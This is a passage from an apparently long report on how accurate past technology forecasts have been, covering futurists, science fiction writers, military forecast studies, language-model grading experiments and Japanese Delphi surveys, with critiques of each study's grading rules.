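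Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) contains over 500 "key expectations" by his own count. Luu graded those in the introduction and first chapter and accepted 8 of 79 as correct. Dixon correctly predicted that people would use mobile phones in most of the places where they used landlines, and that digital cameras would replace 35mm film for consumers by 2010. He wrongly predicted that speech recognition would make typing obsolete by 2008, and that untraceable online payments would end income tax by 2020.

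Luu's marks for Dixon are not entirely consistent. Dixon expected "thousands of amateur disc jockeys" and other hobbyists to broadcast over the internet from garages and bedrooms. Luu marked this wrong because Dixon had drastically underestimated how many people would do it. Yet he marked the camera predictions right, even though he noted that Dixon had underestimated digital cameras too. The broadcasting and camera predictions both seem correct as written. Changing a few such marks would still leave Dixon with a poor record, because Luu would have to reverse 32 verdicts for Dixon to reach 50%.

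### Yegge and the Microsoft memos

Every futurist on the list had done badly, so for comparison Luu added some good forecasters from memory, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who bets against other people's bold claims.

Another was Steve Yegge, a programmer who has worked at Amazon and Google. In 2004 Yegge published ten predictions about the software industry, most of them looking 5 to 10 years ahead. Luu dropped one that wasn't really a prediction and gave the rest 4.5 out of 9. With credit for getting the direction right, the score would be 7 or 8. For example, Yegge wrote that someone would get very rich by letting people socialise, create things and compete lightly with each other in one place online, and Facebook launched that year. Yegge's big miss was expecting Lisp, an old family of programming languages, to become popular. In an earlier review of the same list, Luu put most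 of the misses down to inertia, meaning that a new technology takes longer to displace an old one than its admirers expect.

Luu's other insiders were Microsoft executives. Nathan Myhrvold wrote the memo "Road Kill on the Information Highway" in 1993, and Bill Gates wrote "The Internet Tidal Wave" in 1995. Both became public because of the antitrust case against the company. The executives saw that the web browser could become a platform for other software, like Windows, and that it would matter more than any operating system unless Microsoft prevented this. They gave few dates, so Luu could not calculate a hit rate. Their picture of the future seemed to him about as accurate as Yegge's under the lenient rule, and more ambitious.

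Judging the memos by overall impression is a much easier test than the one Kaku and Dixon faced. Naisbitt also does fairly well on it. Luu found only one concrete prediction in the part of Naisbitt's *Megatrends* that he read, and it was wrong, but he thought the book's general sense of direction was better than that of any other futurist he reviewed. The memos should therefore be compared with the futurists' general visions, and Luu still prefers the memos. Kurzweil's vision of 2010 included driverless cars, robotic legs for paraplegics and computer displays in everyone's glasses. Yegge's and Gates's visions were much closer to what happened.

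### Why the futurists missed

Luu blames the futurists' errors mainly on applying one or two big ideas to every subject. Kurzweil used exponential growth, Kaku used "quantum" effects, and Dixon used the turn of the millennium. They knew most of their subjects only at what Luu calls a "cocktail party" level, which was too little to notice when the big idea didn't fit. They also rarely examined their failures. Kurzweil kept the same method from book to book, whereas Yegge graded his own predictions more harshly than Luu did, and the Microsoft memos discuss the company's earlier mistakes.

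Dixon's forecast about home telephones is a good example of how this goes wrong. He was roughly right that phone lines would keep getting cheaper. From this he concluded that most households in wealthy countries would have several phone numbers by 2005, and that most executives would have far more lines at home than they had for personal use at work when he made the forecast.

Dixon did not explain why anyone would want the extra lines. A family in 1998 might have paid for a second line so that one person could make a call while another used a dial-up modem. Broadband removed that reason by carrying calls and data over one connection, and mobile phones gave each person a number without any new wire. Dixon expected both mobile phones and digital technology to spread even faster than they did. He could have foreseen that people would stop wanting lines, but he extended the price trend and assumed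 that demand would follow. The remark about executives shows that he meant lines in the house, though the forecast looks correct if a family's mobile numbers count.

Dixon made a related mistake about phone bills. He argued that calls would become so cheap that it would cost too much to record the length and distance of each one. Luu rebuts this by comparing the amounts of data. A standard digital phone line carries 64,000 bits per second, so a three-minute call takes up about 1.4 megabytes. A record of who called whom, and for how long, fits into about 200 bytes, which is about 7,000 times less. For Dixon to be right, storing data would have to become enormously more expensive than sending it, and he predicted elsewhere that storage would get much cheaper. Flat-rate calling arrived anyway, so Luu counted the prediction as correct. A hit rate doesn't distinguish between a prediction like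 this and one based on sound reasoning.

### Is the comparison fair?

Luu admits that choosing the insiders from memory introduces "quite a few potential biases". These could be large. If 100 programmers each published nine unrelated predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true, about ten of them would get five or more right by luck, and those are the ones people would remember a decade later. Luu replies that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and that a sample of Yegge's other old posts had a similar success rate. This helps, but the sample was informal, and Luu did not publish a separate count of the later predictions.

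The memos have their own selection problem. Lawyers who wanted to show that Microsoft feared the browser had good reason to look for documents that took it seriously, since a memo that dismissed the internet would have been less useful to them.

There is also good evidence that inside knowledge isn't enough. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting significant market share. Luu notes that Ballmer's information was as good as Gates's had been a decade earlier. Luu, who later worked at Google, says quite a few people there were calling for very large bets on deep learning in 2012. A competitor with the same information ignored it for years. If Luu had remembered these insiders first, the comparison would have come out differently.

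Shorter horizons only partly explain why the insiders did better. Kaku was predicting 2020 from 1997, a much harder task than Yegge's. But Dixon's predictions were for dates as close as Yegge's, or closer. He expected power cables to carry much of the long-distance data traffic by 2001, offices to be redesigned around speech recognition by 2002, and video phones to be everywhere by 2005. None of this happened on time.

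A bigger problem is that the two sets of predictions may not have been equally difficult. Yegge predicted moderate changes in his own industry, while Dixon covered tax, medicine, schools and religion, and expected upheaval in most of them. Nobody has a baseline for either set. Yegge's nine predictions are also a small sample. If they were independent, a score of 4.5 would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 77%. Even the bottom of that range is above Dixon's 10%, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap, but the way Luu found Yegge might.

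Luu's case against the futurists is therefore much better supported than his case for the insiders. He chose the futurists without knowing how they would do, and they failed at both short-term and long-term predictions. The insiders show that someone with deep knowledge can sometimes predict accurately ten years ahead, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Three science fiction writers

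Karnofsky reached a more cheerful conclusion from much older predictions. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics often objected that nobody can say anything useful about the future that far ahead. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he worked with Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they were the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, famous for entertaining stories rather than good forecasts. The choice may still favor better forecasters somewhat, since writers whose imagined futures soon look silly are less likely to stay famous.

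Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction about technology that it could find. Karnofsky's figures cover those at least 30 years ahead. Arb marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty at the time on a scale from 1 to 5:

1. Most people knew it already
2. Experts broadly agreed on it
3. A guess, but in line with existing trends
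4. Bolder than the trend suggested, or unusually specific
5. "Prescient", because there was no trend to extend

The table shows the hit rates. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous cases and near misses, which are counted as wrong in the last column. That column and the one on economic and cultural effects are calculated from his counts.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology can do | Economic and cultural effects | Difficulty 4 or 5 | All, near misses and ambiguous cases wrong |
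|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) | 48% (10 of 21) | 35% (23 of 66) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) | 58% (14 of 24) | 40% (129 of 325) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) | 6% (1 of 17) | 28% (19 of 67) |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein's bad. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky says this prediction would have impressed him even in 2004. Many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting, and some of Heinlein's were nearly trivial, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for what counts as "fine", and gives examples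 so that readers can judge for themselves.

All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than what effects it would have. Across the three, 51% of the predictions about capabilities were right, compared with 35% of those about effects. Dixon's phone predictions failed in the same way, getting the price about right but people's behaviour wrong.

The difficulty ratings are less convincing. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their hard predictions than on the rest, which is odd if "hard" means "unlikely to come true". The numbers are small enough for this to be luck. But the raters also knew how the predictions had turned out, and people use the word "prescient" for predictions that came true, so the raters may have dismissed bold claims that failed as silly instead of rating them as hard.

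Another weakness is that most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the same author's average horizon, so a correct mark for one of them is weak evidence about timing. Only 25 predictions were about technology, difficult and clearly dated. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong, and 7 were ambiguous or near misses.

### Luu's reply

Luu objected that Karnofsky inflated the scores by dropping near misses, which Luu argued should count as misses. This would lower Asimov's score by at most nine points, Clarke's by seven and Heinlein's by three, as the last column of the table shows. Luu accepts that the three writers would still come out well ahead of Kaku, Dixon and Kurzweil.

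Luu's complaint about vague statements is more serious. Arb's own write-up says the predictions are "usually very vague" and that almost none give a year, a technology and a measure. Luu found a passage marked "unambiguously right" that is only a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports. Other passages say something "may well" happen, or that an existing trend will become somewhat more important. He would have refused to grade any of these. Removing easy hits would lower the scores, but how much depends on how many there are.

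A hurried grader could also easily mark a prediction wrong when it had come true under a different name. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study for Arb, recalls that he very often smirked at an old claim and then realised that this had happened. He gives the example of Asimov's forecast for Mars in 2014, that only unmanned ships would have landed and a manned mission would be "in the works".

Arb paid readers who found mistakes, and it changed some of its marks as a result. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant central control of every plane. Arb agreed to change the mark to "ambiguous", though the reader still thought the prediction was simply wrong.

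Most of the gap between Luu's 3–10% and Karnofsky's 32–47% seems to come from which sentences each side counts as predictions and how bold the forecasters were. The two also disagree about what follows for AI. Karnofsky thinks that if casual guesses by novelists were right nearly half the time, forecasts that use evidence, counterarguments and probabilities deserve to be taken seriously. Luu thinks a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it, and that adding one doesn't improve a futurist's argument.

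### A forecaster who expected too little

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis made the opposite mistake from Kurzweil. In 1995 he published a paper predicting what the information revolution would bring by 2015, and he reviewed those predictions in *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (Makridakis, 2017).

He had listed twelve things that people would do through a computer, including video calls, shopping, banking, reading the news and getting medical advice. He had also expected wireless access to them from anywhere in the world. All twelve came true, but they were fairly easy predictions. Subscribers to services such as CompuServe could already shop, read the news and book flights from home computers in the 1980s, so he was mostly predicting that these habits would spread.

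Makridakis says he failed to foresee the importance of the internet and smartphones, which he considers the two most important inventions of the period. He also missed search engines, social networks and free cloud storage. Missed developments, meaning important things the forecaster never predicted, do not lower a forecaster's hit rate, because there is no statement to mark wrong. Gates wrote his memo about the internet in the same year as Makridakis's paper, although Makridakis knew far more about forecasting as a discipline. This contrast is one of the better pieces of evidence for Luu's view of insiders.

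Makridakis graded some of his 1995 predictions generously. He had predicted that by 2015 there would be "little need for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks", and he counts this as correct, but millions of people were still doing such work in warehouses, factories and call centres in 2015.

He concluded from the exercise that he should stop extrapolating in a straight line. He then predicted that AI would probably change the next twenty years many times more than digital technology had changed the previous twenty. Someone who had just graded Kurzweil would have drawn the opposite lesson, so one forecaster's errors are weak evidence of the direction in which the next forecast will be wrong.

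### Grading by machine

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, too much work to repeat for every well-known forecaster. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Jonny Spicer (2025) asked readers whose predictions to grade next if language models could do part of the work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer describes a first test on a single newspaper article by Asimov.

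Arb's human readers had found 14 predictions in the article. A model found 15, and these matched 10 of Arb's 14 (71%). Some of the model's predictions were different parts of the same Arb prediction. The model gave the same score as Arb for 7 of the 10 matches (70%), so it reproduced half of Arb's entries with the same score.

These rates are very rough. With only ten matched predictions, the true agreement on scores could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, which tended to be more lenient, and then reported one run that seemed representative. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have long since surpassed. On different runs over the same article, GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions and o1 found 12 to 17. As with human graders, part of the disagreement was about what counts as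 one prediction. Spicer thinks the model merged a space station and a return to the Moon with other claims about space.

A much larger attempt, *Predictions*, appeared on Yegge's website in June 2026. To produce the page, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read all 145 essays Yegge had published before 2026, extracted 716 claims about the future and graded each as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Other AI agents then tried to refute the strongest cases. The page shows about two dozen entries, chosen for being quotable and clearly dated, and warns readers not to treat them as a hit rate. It gives no rate of agreement with human graders.

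Grades can be compared for one entry, Yegge's 2004 prediction that XML databases would be more popular than relational databases by 2011. Relational databases stayed on top, but NoSQL, a different kind of rival, became popular. The model gave the prediction partial credit. Luu had counted it as a hit because of NoSQL, and Yegge gave himself 0.2 out of 1.

The misses on the page help us judge Luu's diagnosis. In most of them, Yegge repeated a prediction he made for years, that dynamically typed languages, which check the kinds of data in a program only as it runs, would beat statically typed ones. This was his own big idea, and he was wrong about it in the field he knew best. He also misjudged AI from close up. At the end of 2024 he mocked the idea that AI agents would let bosses launch apps without hiring developers. Within months he had changed his mind, and he later co-wrote a book about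 programming with AI.

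## Large collections of published technology forecasts

Grading one author's forecasts doesn't show whether that author was typical. Some researchers have pooled forecasts from many publications, but their results for long-range technology forecasts differ widely. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported an average accuracy of 76% for forecasts made even further ahead. Both teams worked carefully, but they differed in which sentences they accepted as forecasts, how they treated the date, and what a technology had to do to count as having arrived.

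### The Defense Department's collection

The lower figure comes from work for the US Defense Department, which wanted to know what kinds of technology forecasts it could rely on. It hired the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became Bryce Space and Technology. The company analysed about 300 forecasts in 2011, which led to the article by Fye and colleagues. Carie Mullins, one of its four authors, extended the work in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts for that report found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents from government, industry, universities and other public sources. They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could establish the outcomes of 1,055.

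So about half of the assessable forecasts were never graded. Events that happened usually leave more documents than events that didn't, so the graded forecasts may be more accurate than the rest.

For each forecast, the team recorded nine attributes, including the method, the horizon, the type of technology and the country. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, compared with 14% for longer horizons. Quantitative methods were the most accurate. But experts made the most forecasts of events that had happened at all, whether on time or not, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting *if* something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting *when*. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others, but the team could not explain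 why from the data.

### The 30% rule

The analysts counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. For a forecast made in year $m$ about year $f$, the year of the event, $e$, has to satisfy

$$|e - f| \le 0.3\,(f - m).$$

A 1990 forecast about 2000 counts as correct if the event happened at any time from 1997 to 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event has to fall inside that range. A forecast fails if the event comes either too early or too late.

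The allowed error grows with the forecast's horizon, from a year and a half for a five-year forecast to six years for a 20-year forecast. The long-range forecasts did worse even though they had more room for error. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts with horizons over 20 years as outliers, so the 14% describes only horizons of 11 to 20 years. The forecasts in Kott and Perconti's own study start at about 20 years, so the two studies hardly overlap.

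### A follow-up on longer horizons

Muehlhauser thought the Tauri Group's method unusually transparent, so he commissioned the company to repeat the exercise for forecasts looking ten or more years ahead, on subjects including technology, population, the economy and energy. The researchers publicly registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose tests after seeing the results. Muehlhauser notes that they departed from the plan in one respect, because one of the planned source documents was unsuitable and they needed additional ones to reach their target of 400 forecasts.

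*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) used 16 documents, all but three from before 1985. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and verified 435. Under the 30% rule, 152 of the 435 (35%) succeeded, and the technology forecasts did about as well, at 37%. Both rates are far above the earlier 14%, although the same company applied the same rule to similarly long horizons. Muehlhauser had picked documents that looked analytically rigorous, which may be part of the reason. The choice of documents can more than double the hit rate even when the grading rule stays the same.

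Hit rates were nearly equal across horizons, and Mullins concluded that no horizon was more accurate than another, but forecasts with long horizons were counted as correct within a much wider window of years. Her baseline was a random guess, assuming the event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years (the longest horizon plus the largest timing error, after removing outliers). Such a guess succeeds with a probability equal to the width of its window divided by 59. This averages 21% over horizons from 1 to 36 years, and she compared every method with that one number. The last column of the table applies her formula to each group of horizons separately.

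| Horizon | Successes | Hit rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 17% |
| Over 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 31% |

The forecasters did nearly three times as well as the guess at ten years but barely beat it beyond 20. On this reading, accuracy does fall over longer horizons, as Fye and colleagues had found, but the widening window hides the decline.

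Muehlhauser finds the random-guess baselines in both studies unconvincing. One problem is that the formula treats every event as certain to happen at some point in the 59 years, but 43% of the events in Mullins's sample had not happened when her team checked. Allowing for this would lower all three baselines, but they would still be higher for longer-range forecasts.

### Method or document?

In the 2018 results, quantitative trend analysis succeeded 48% of the time, qualitative trend analysis 41%, models 38%, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%. Mullins states that every method is more accurate than an uninformed guess. That is wrong for expert opinion, which scored 17% after she removed outliers, below her 21% baseline for guessing. She tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and took the lack of clear evidence that it was worse as a sign that it was better.

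A bigger problem is that the forecasts for different methods came from different documents. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report. Quantitative trend analysis had three main sources, with hit rates of 68% for a NASA study of space, 42% for a United Nations study of city growth, and 20% for another UN body's study of agriculture. The gap between the highest and lowest of these three rates is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods. The ranking of methods may therefore mostly reflect differences between documents and subjects.

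The idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when also doesn't hold in this sample. Excluding outliers, 19 of the 58 events forecast by experts had happened, whether or not on time (33%), compared with 52 of the 78 forecast from quantitative trends (67%). Almost all the expert forecasts came from one panel, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it gives little reason to rely on that finding.

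Both Tauri studies also found that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. This is weak support for using a forecast date as a central estimate, because it leaves out the events that had not happened, which were 187 of the 435 in the 2018 sample. A few of these could never be "late", such as forecasts that a situation would continue. Most of the others were too optimistic, by an amount nobody knows yet. If about half of the 248 events that did happen came late, about 70% of the sample was late or still outstanding.

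### Military forecasts for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory. They had noticed that many writers of the 1990s, thinking about war after the collapse of the Soviet Union, chose 2020 as their target year. They searched for works that named this date and gave enough technical detail, and settled on five sources:

- a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer
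- a 1996 magazine article that gathered forecasts for general readers
- a 1996 think-tank report
- the findings of the "Army After Next" project, in which Army officers studied future warfare, although some of these were for 2025
- a 2000 book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon

They took 81 statements from these, including "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything purely naval or airborne, and technologies too sensitive to check from public sources.

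The judges were ten civilian Army scientists in senior technical posts, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience. They worked independently and could skip subjects outside their fields, so each statement had between 4 and 10 judges. They scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit in between. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of an average, and gave extra weight to published evidence and to the judges who knew the field best.

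A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, had put one on sale, or was using one in operations, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require wide use because armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons, so requiring it would have tested forecasts of politics as well as technology. Their standard is sensible for a laboratory that wants to know what engineers will be able to build, but it is much easier to meet than most readers would expect for a statement about what armies will use.

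Kott and Perconti give three accuracy figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average mark | 0.76 |
| Statements with a mark of at least 0.5 | 66 of 81 (0.81) |
| Statements pointing to a field with significant progress and active research | At least 72 of 81 (0.89) |

The measure behind the 0.89 would count a 1970 forecast of commercial fusion power by 2000 as correct, because researchers have made real progress on fusion and governments still fund it. The 0.89 is therefore not a hit rate in the ordinary sense. The 0.81 depends on statements that were exactly half true, and without those, 59 of the 81 pass, or 73%.

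Kott became more confident in the result over time. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019), an article for general readers, said that long-term military predictions are right about 70–80% of the time. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, gives the accuracy as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". This wording implies that 76% is the minimum, but the paper's scores give 73% if a forecast must be more than half true to count as accurate, and requiring the technology to be in wide use would give a lower figure.

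### One forecast under both rules

A 1995 prediction that a technology would arrive in 2015 has a 20-year horizon, so under the 30% rule the technology can arrive up to six years early or late, from 2009 to 2021. Kott and Perconti's rule requires only that a working system exist by the target year.

| First working system | Timing error | 30% rule | Kott and Perconti's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −10 years | Fails | Passes |
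| 2012 | −3 years | Passes | Passes |
| 2018 | +3 years | Passes | Fails |
| 2025 | +10 years | Fails | Fails |

If the technology arrived in 2005, the forecast was off by half its horizon. That is a failure for someone who wanted to know when to build a factory, but a success for someone deciding in 1995 whether the technology was worth researching. The 30% rule suits questions about when a technology will arrive, and Kott and Perconti's rule suits questions about whether it will be possible by a deadline.

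Mullins's 2018 sample suggests that much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from the forecasts themselves and from what counts as arrival, rather than from the date rule. About half of the events that happened came on time or early, so a rule of "by the forecast year" would have passed something like a third of her forecasts, roughly as many as the 30% rule did, though not the same ones. If she had ignored dates and passed every forecast whose event had happened at all, her hit rate would still have been only 57%. This is only a rough check, because her sample covers more than technology.

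The date a technology is judged to have arrived can shift by decades depending on how arrival is defined. Mullins, for example, counts a forecast that flying cars would *exist* by 2010 as fulfilled, because someone had built one, but not a forecast that they would be *commonplace*. Her team judged each forecast by its wording. Kott and Perconti counted nearly every technology as having arrived once it existed, so a single demonstration in one country was enough.

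### Testing the 76%

Many of the 81 statements originally had qualifiers, for example that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well. Kott and Perconti deleted these and graded a flat statement that the technology would be available. Mullins's team had a written rule that treated "will", "likely" and "probably" as firm forecasts, and excluded anything with "may", "could" or "possible" as not a forecast. The same sentence could therefore count as a success in the military study and be excluded from Mullins's.

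Deleting a qualifier doesn't always help the forecaster, who also gets the full blame if the technology fails to arrive. But it hides how confident the writers were, so we can't tell from the 76% whether they were well calibrated. O'Hanlon, who contributed to 33 of the 81 statements, discussed his uncertainties at length. Kott and Perconti say they had to ignore those discussions, which is one reason they refused to compare the five sources.

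They also dropped vague statements, such as one about the "growing role of information". If this affected the score, it probably lowered it, since vague statements are hard to prove wrong. The remaining statements were still vague enough that the judges had to guess what the writers meant.

A more serious problem is that some of the statements were already true when the forecasters made them. The rule requires a working system anywhere by 2020, but not a new one. O'Hanlon predicted that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, but the Soviet Union had sent radio-controlled tanks into Finland in the winter of 1939–40. Six of the eight judges gave this statement full marks, one gave it 0.7, and one zero. Soviet tanks could also fire laser-guided missiles from their guns in the 1980s. Peters predicted in 1991 that drones would serve as scouts, which Israel's drones had done in Lebanon in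 1982. O'Hanlon also predicted that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, but JSTARS had already done this in the 1991 Gulf War.

The writers surely had something more advanced in mind, and Kott and Perconti may have lost the new part when they shortened the statements. Mullins graded the same kind of statement the opposite way. One forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so her team recorded a timing error of −42 years and graded the forecast a failure. Five of the 12 outliers she removed describe events that had already happened when the forecast was made. Neither grade makes much sense for something that already existed, so it would be better to leave such statements out.

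Leaving out the statements that were already true would not overturn Kott and Perconti's result. If 20 of the 81 statements were already true and all received full marks, the other 61 would still average about 68%.

Pooling also hides disagreements among the forecasters. The list includes O'Hanlon's prediction that electromagnetic guns will *not* be available on ground or air platforms and Peters's prediction that one will operate on an aerial gunship. O'Hanlon also expected no laser weapons on such platforms, while Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft. O'Hanlon doubted that battlefield networks could carry images, while the magazine expected live video from soldiers' helmets. At most one side of each disagreement can be right. A planner in 2000 who had read all five sources would have had to choose between these predictions,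 and an average accuracy of 76% does not help with that choice.

Kott and Perconti published in 2018, so the judges scored the predictions at least a year and probably two before the target date. This makes the test harder for most statements, because a system that appeared in 2019 came too late to count. It makes the test easier for predictions that something would *not* happen, such as O'Hanlon's on lasers and electromagnetic guns, because they could still have proved wrong after the judging. Only a few of the 81 statements were of this kind, so the early judging probably lowered the forecasters' scores slightly overall.

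The choice of judges could matter more. They knew the field well, unlike most of the volunteers who graded Kurzweil. But they worked for the Army, and Kott and Perconti helped to run a laboratory with a budget of over $1 billion a year, which had an interest in finding that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone adjusted a mark for this reason. A second panel from outside the military would show whether the choice of judges affected the marks, and how much the marks depend on the way Kott and Perconti resolved disagreements.

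Finally, the study doesn't count developments that the forecasts missed. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most profound limitation, and say that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes. The Tauri studies have the same limitation. A country that prepared for all 81 technologies could still be defeated by a technology that wasn't on the list.

Kott's 2019 article describes a decision that the forecasts behind the 76% figure could not have improved. The Army's Future Combat Systems program, which was supposed to produce a family of light, networked vehicles, collapsed in 2009. Kott argues that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology was still decades away. To do so, it would have had to forecast when the equipment would work reliably in large numbers, which can't be learned from a list of things that will exist somewhere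 by 2020. Kott proposes extending measured trends instead. He found, for example, that a measure of the energy a weapon can direct at its target, relative to its weight, doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years since. But he fitted this curve to past data and reports no test of forecasts made from it.

### Information and physical technologies

Kott and Perconti's accuracy varies widely by subject:

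| Category | Average mark | Example of a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 | Multispectral sensors will be available |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 | A drone will work as a jammer |
| Command and control | 0.81 | Computers will be widely used on the battlefield |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 | A mortar round will be precision-guided |
| Protection | 0.67 | A system will defend against missiles in a war zone |
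| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 | Soldiers will wear armored exoskeletons |
| Weapons against targets in sight | 0.50 | An electromagnetic gun will fire from an aircraft |

The first three categories, which cover gathering, moving or disrupting information, together average 0.87 over 38 statements. The four physical categories average 0.65 over 43. If half marks count as a pass, 36 of the 38 information statements pass, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the statements were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Many of them rely on cheap drones and better computers, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure implies.

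A much older collection shows the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate the list, and they judged about 45% of it accurate, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) divides the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%. Including the Tauri Group's finding on computers and robots, computing forecasts did better than others in three collections, each with different graders and rules.

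Albright suggests that computing's rising capability and falling cost were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends. That fits Fye and colleagues' finding that quantitative methods did best. Kott and Perconti, more cautiously, say the reasons are far from obvious.

Part of the gap in the military study may come from how the forecasters phrased their statements. "Multispectral sensors will be available" is easy to satisfy, and the Landsat 1 satellite had already carried one in 1972. A statement from the Army After Next project, by contrast, was that an airframe will lift a light combat vehicle with its crew inside and carry it over 1,500 km at up to 200 km/h. That forecast could fail in many more ways because it gives both a distance and a speed. Nobody rated how hard the 81 statements were, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference between 0.87 and 0.65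 would remain if the two groups had been equally bold.

The rule about working systems may also favor information technology. A small team can build and demonstrate software or a new sensor, while a new tank takes a large program and many years. If one demonstration anywhere is enough, technologies that are easier to demonstrate will pass more often, even if they take just as long as others to reach ordinary soldiers.

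Although AI is an information technology, the 80% and the 87% may not apply to forecasts about it. Several of the 81 statements describe machines that make judgments, such as a sensor that recognises targets by itself or a gun that finds its own target and fires. But these statements passed or failed on whether someone had a working system, not on how often it picked the right target.

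## Delphi surveys of experts

Expert opinion had the lowest hit rate of any method in Mullins's sample, and nearly all of those forecasts came from one of the first large Delphi surveys, which RAND published in 1964. RAND had developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to question experts in several rounds. Japan has run a national Delphi survey on future technology about every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes Japan as the only country to have done so without interruption. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, took over the surveys in 1992, starting with the fifth, and its panels and contractors have graded the older surveys.

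### From a statement to a year

The procedure for the ninth survey was typical. According to NISTEP's *将来社会を支える科学技術の予測調査* (2010), it had five steps:

1. Twelve panels, with 135 experts in all, wrote 832 topics. Each topic is a statement about something that might exist by 2040. One describes a portable device that detects its owner's location, works out what information the owner needs from details such as age and health, and delivers it.
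2. NISTEP sent a questionnaire to 3,992 people, many of whom the panels had nominated, and 3,337 replied. They rated their own expertise on each topic and skipped those they knew nothing about.
3. For each topic, they chose the period in which the technology would first work anywhere in the world: 2011–2015, 2016–2020, 2021–2030, 2031–2040 or later. They could also answer that it already worked, that it never would, or that they didn't know. A second question asked when people in Japan would be using it.
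4. A few weeks later, the same people saw the group's answers and could change their own. This time 2,900 replied.
5. NISTEP lined up the answers from earliest to latest. The middle one, the median, became the forecast. The answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line marked the spread.

For the portable device, the median was 2014 for a working technology and 2019 for use in Japan.

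These years look more precise than the answers they are based on, because respondents chose periods of five or ten years and a single year has to be interpolated. If 30 of 100 answers fall before 2021 and 40 fall in 2021–2030, the 50th answer is placed halfway through that decade, which makes the median about 2025.

### What the spread measures

A spread of 2018 to 2026 means that half of the answers fell between those years. Nobody asked the experts for a probability, so the spread doesn't show that they saw a 50% chance of the event happening in that period. If every expert thought "2022, give or take 15 years", they would all tick the same box and the spread would be narrow.

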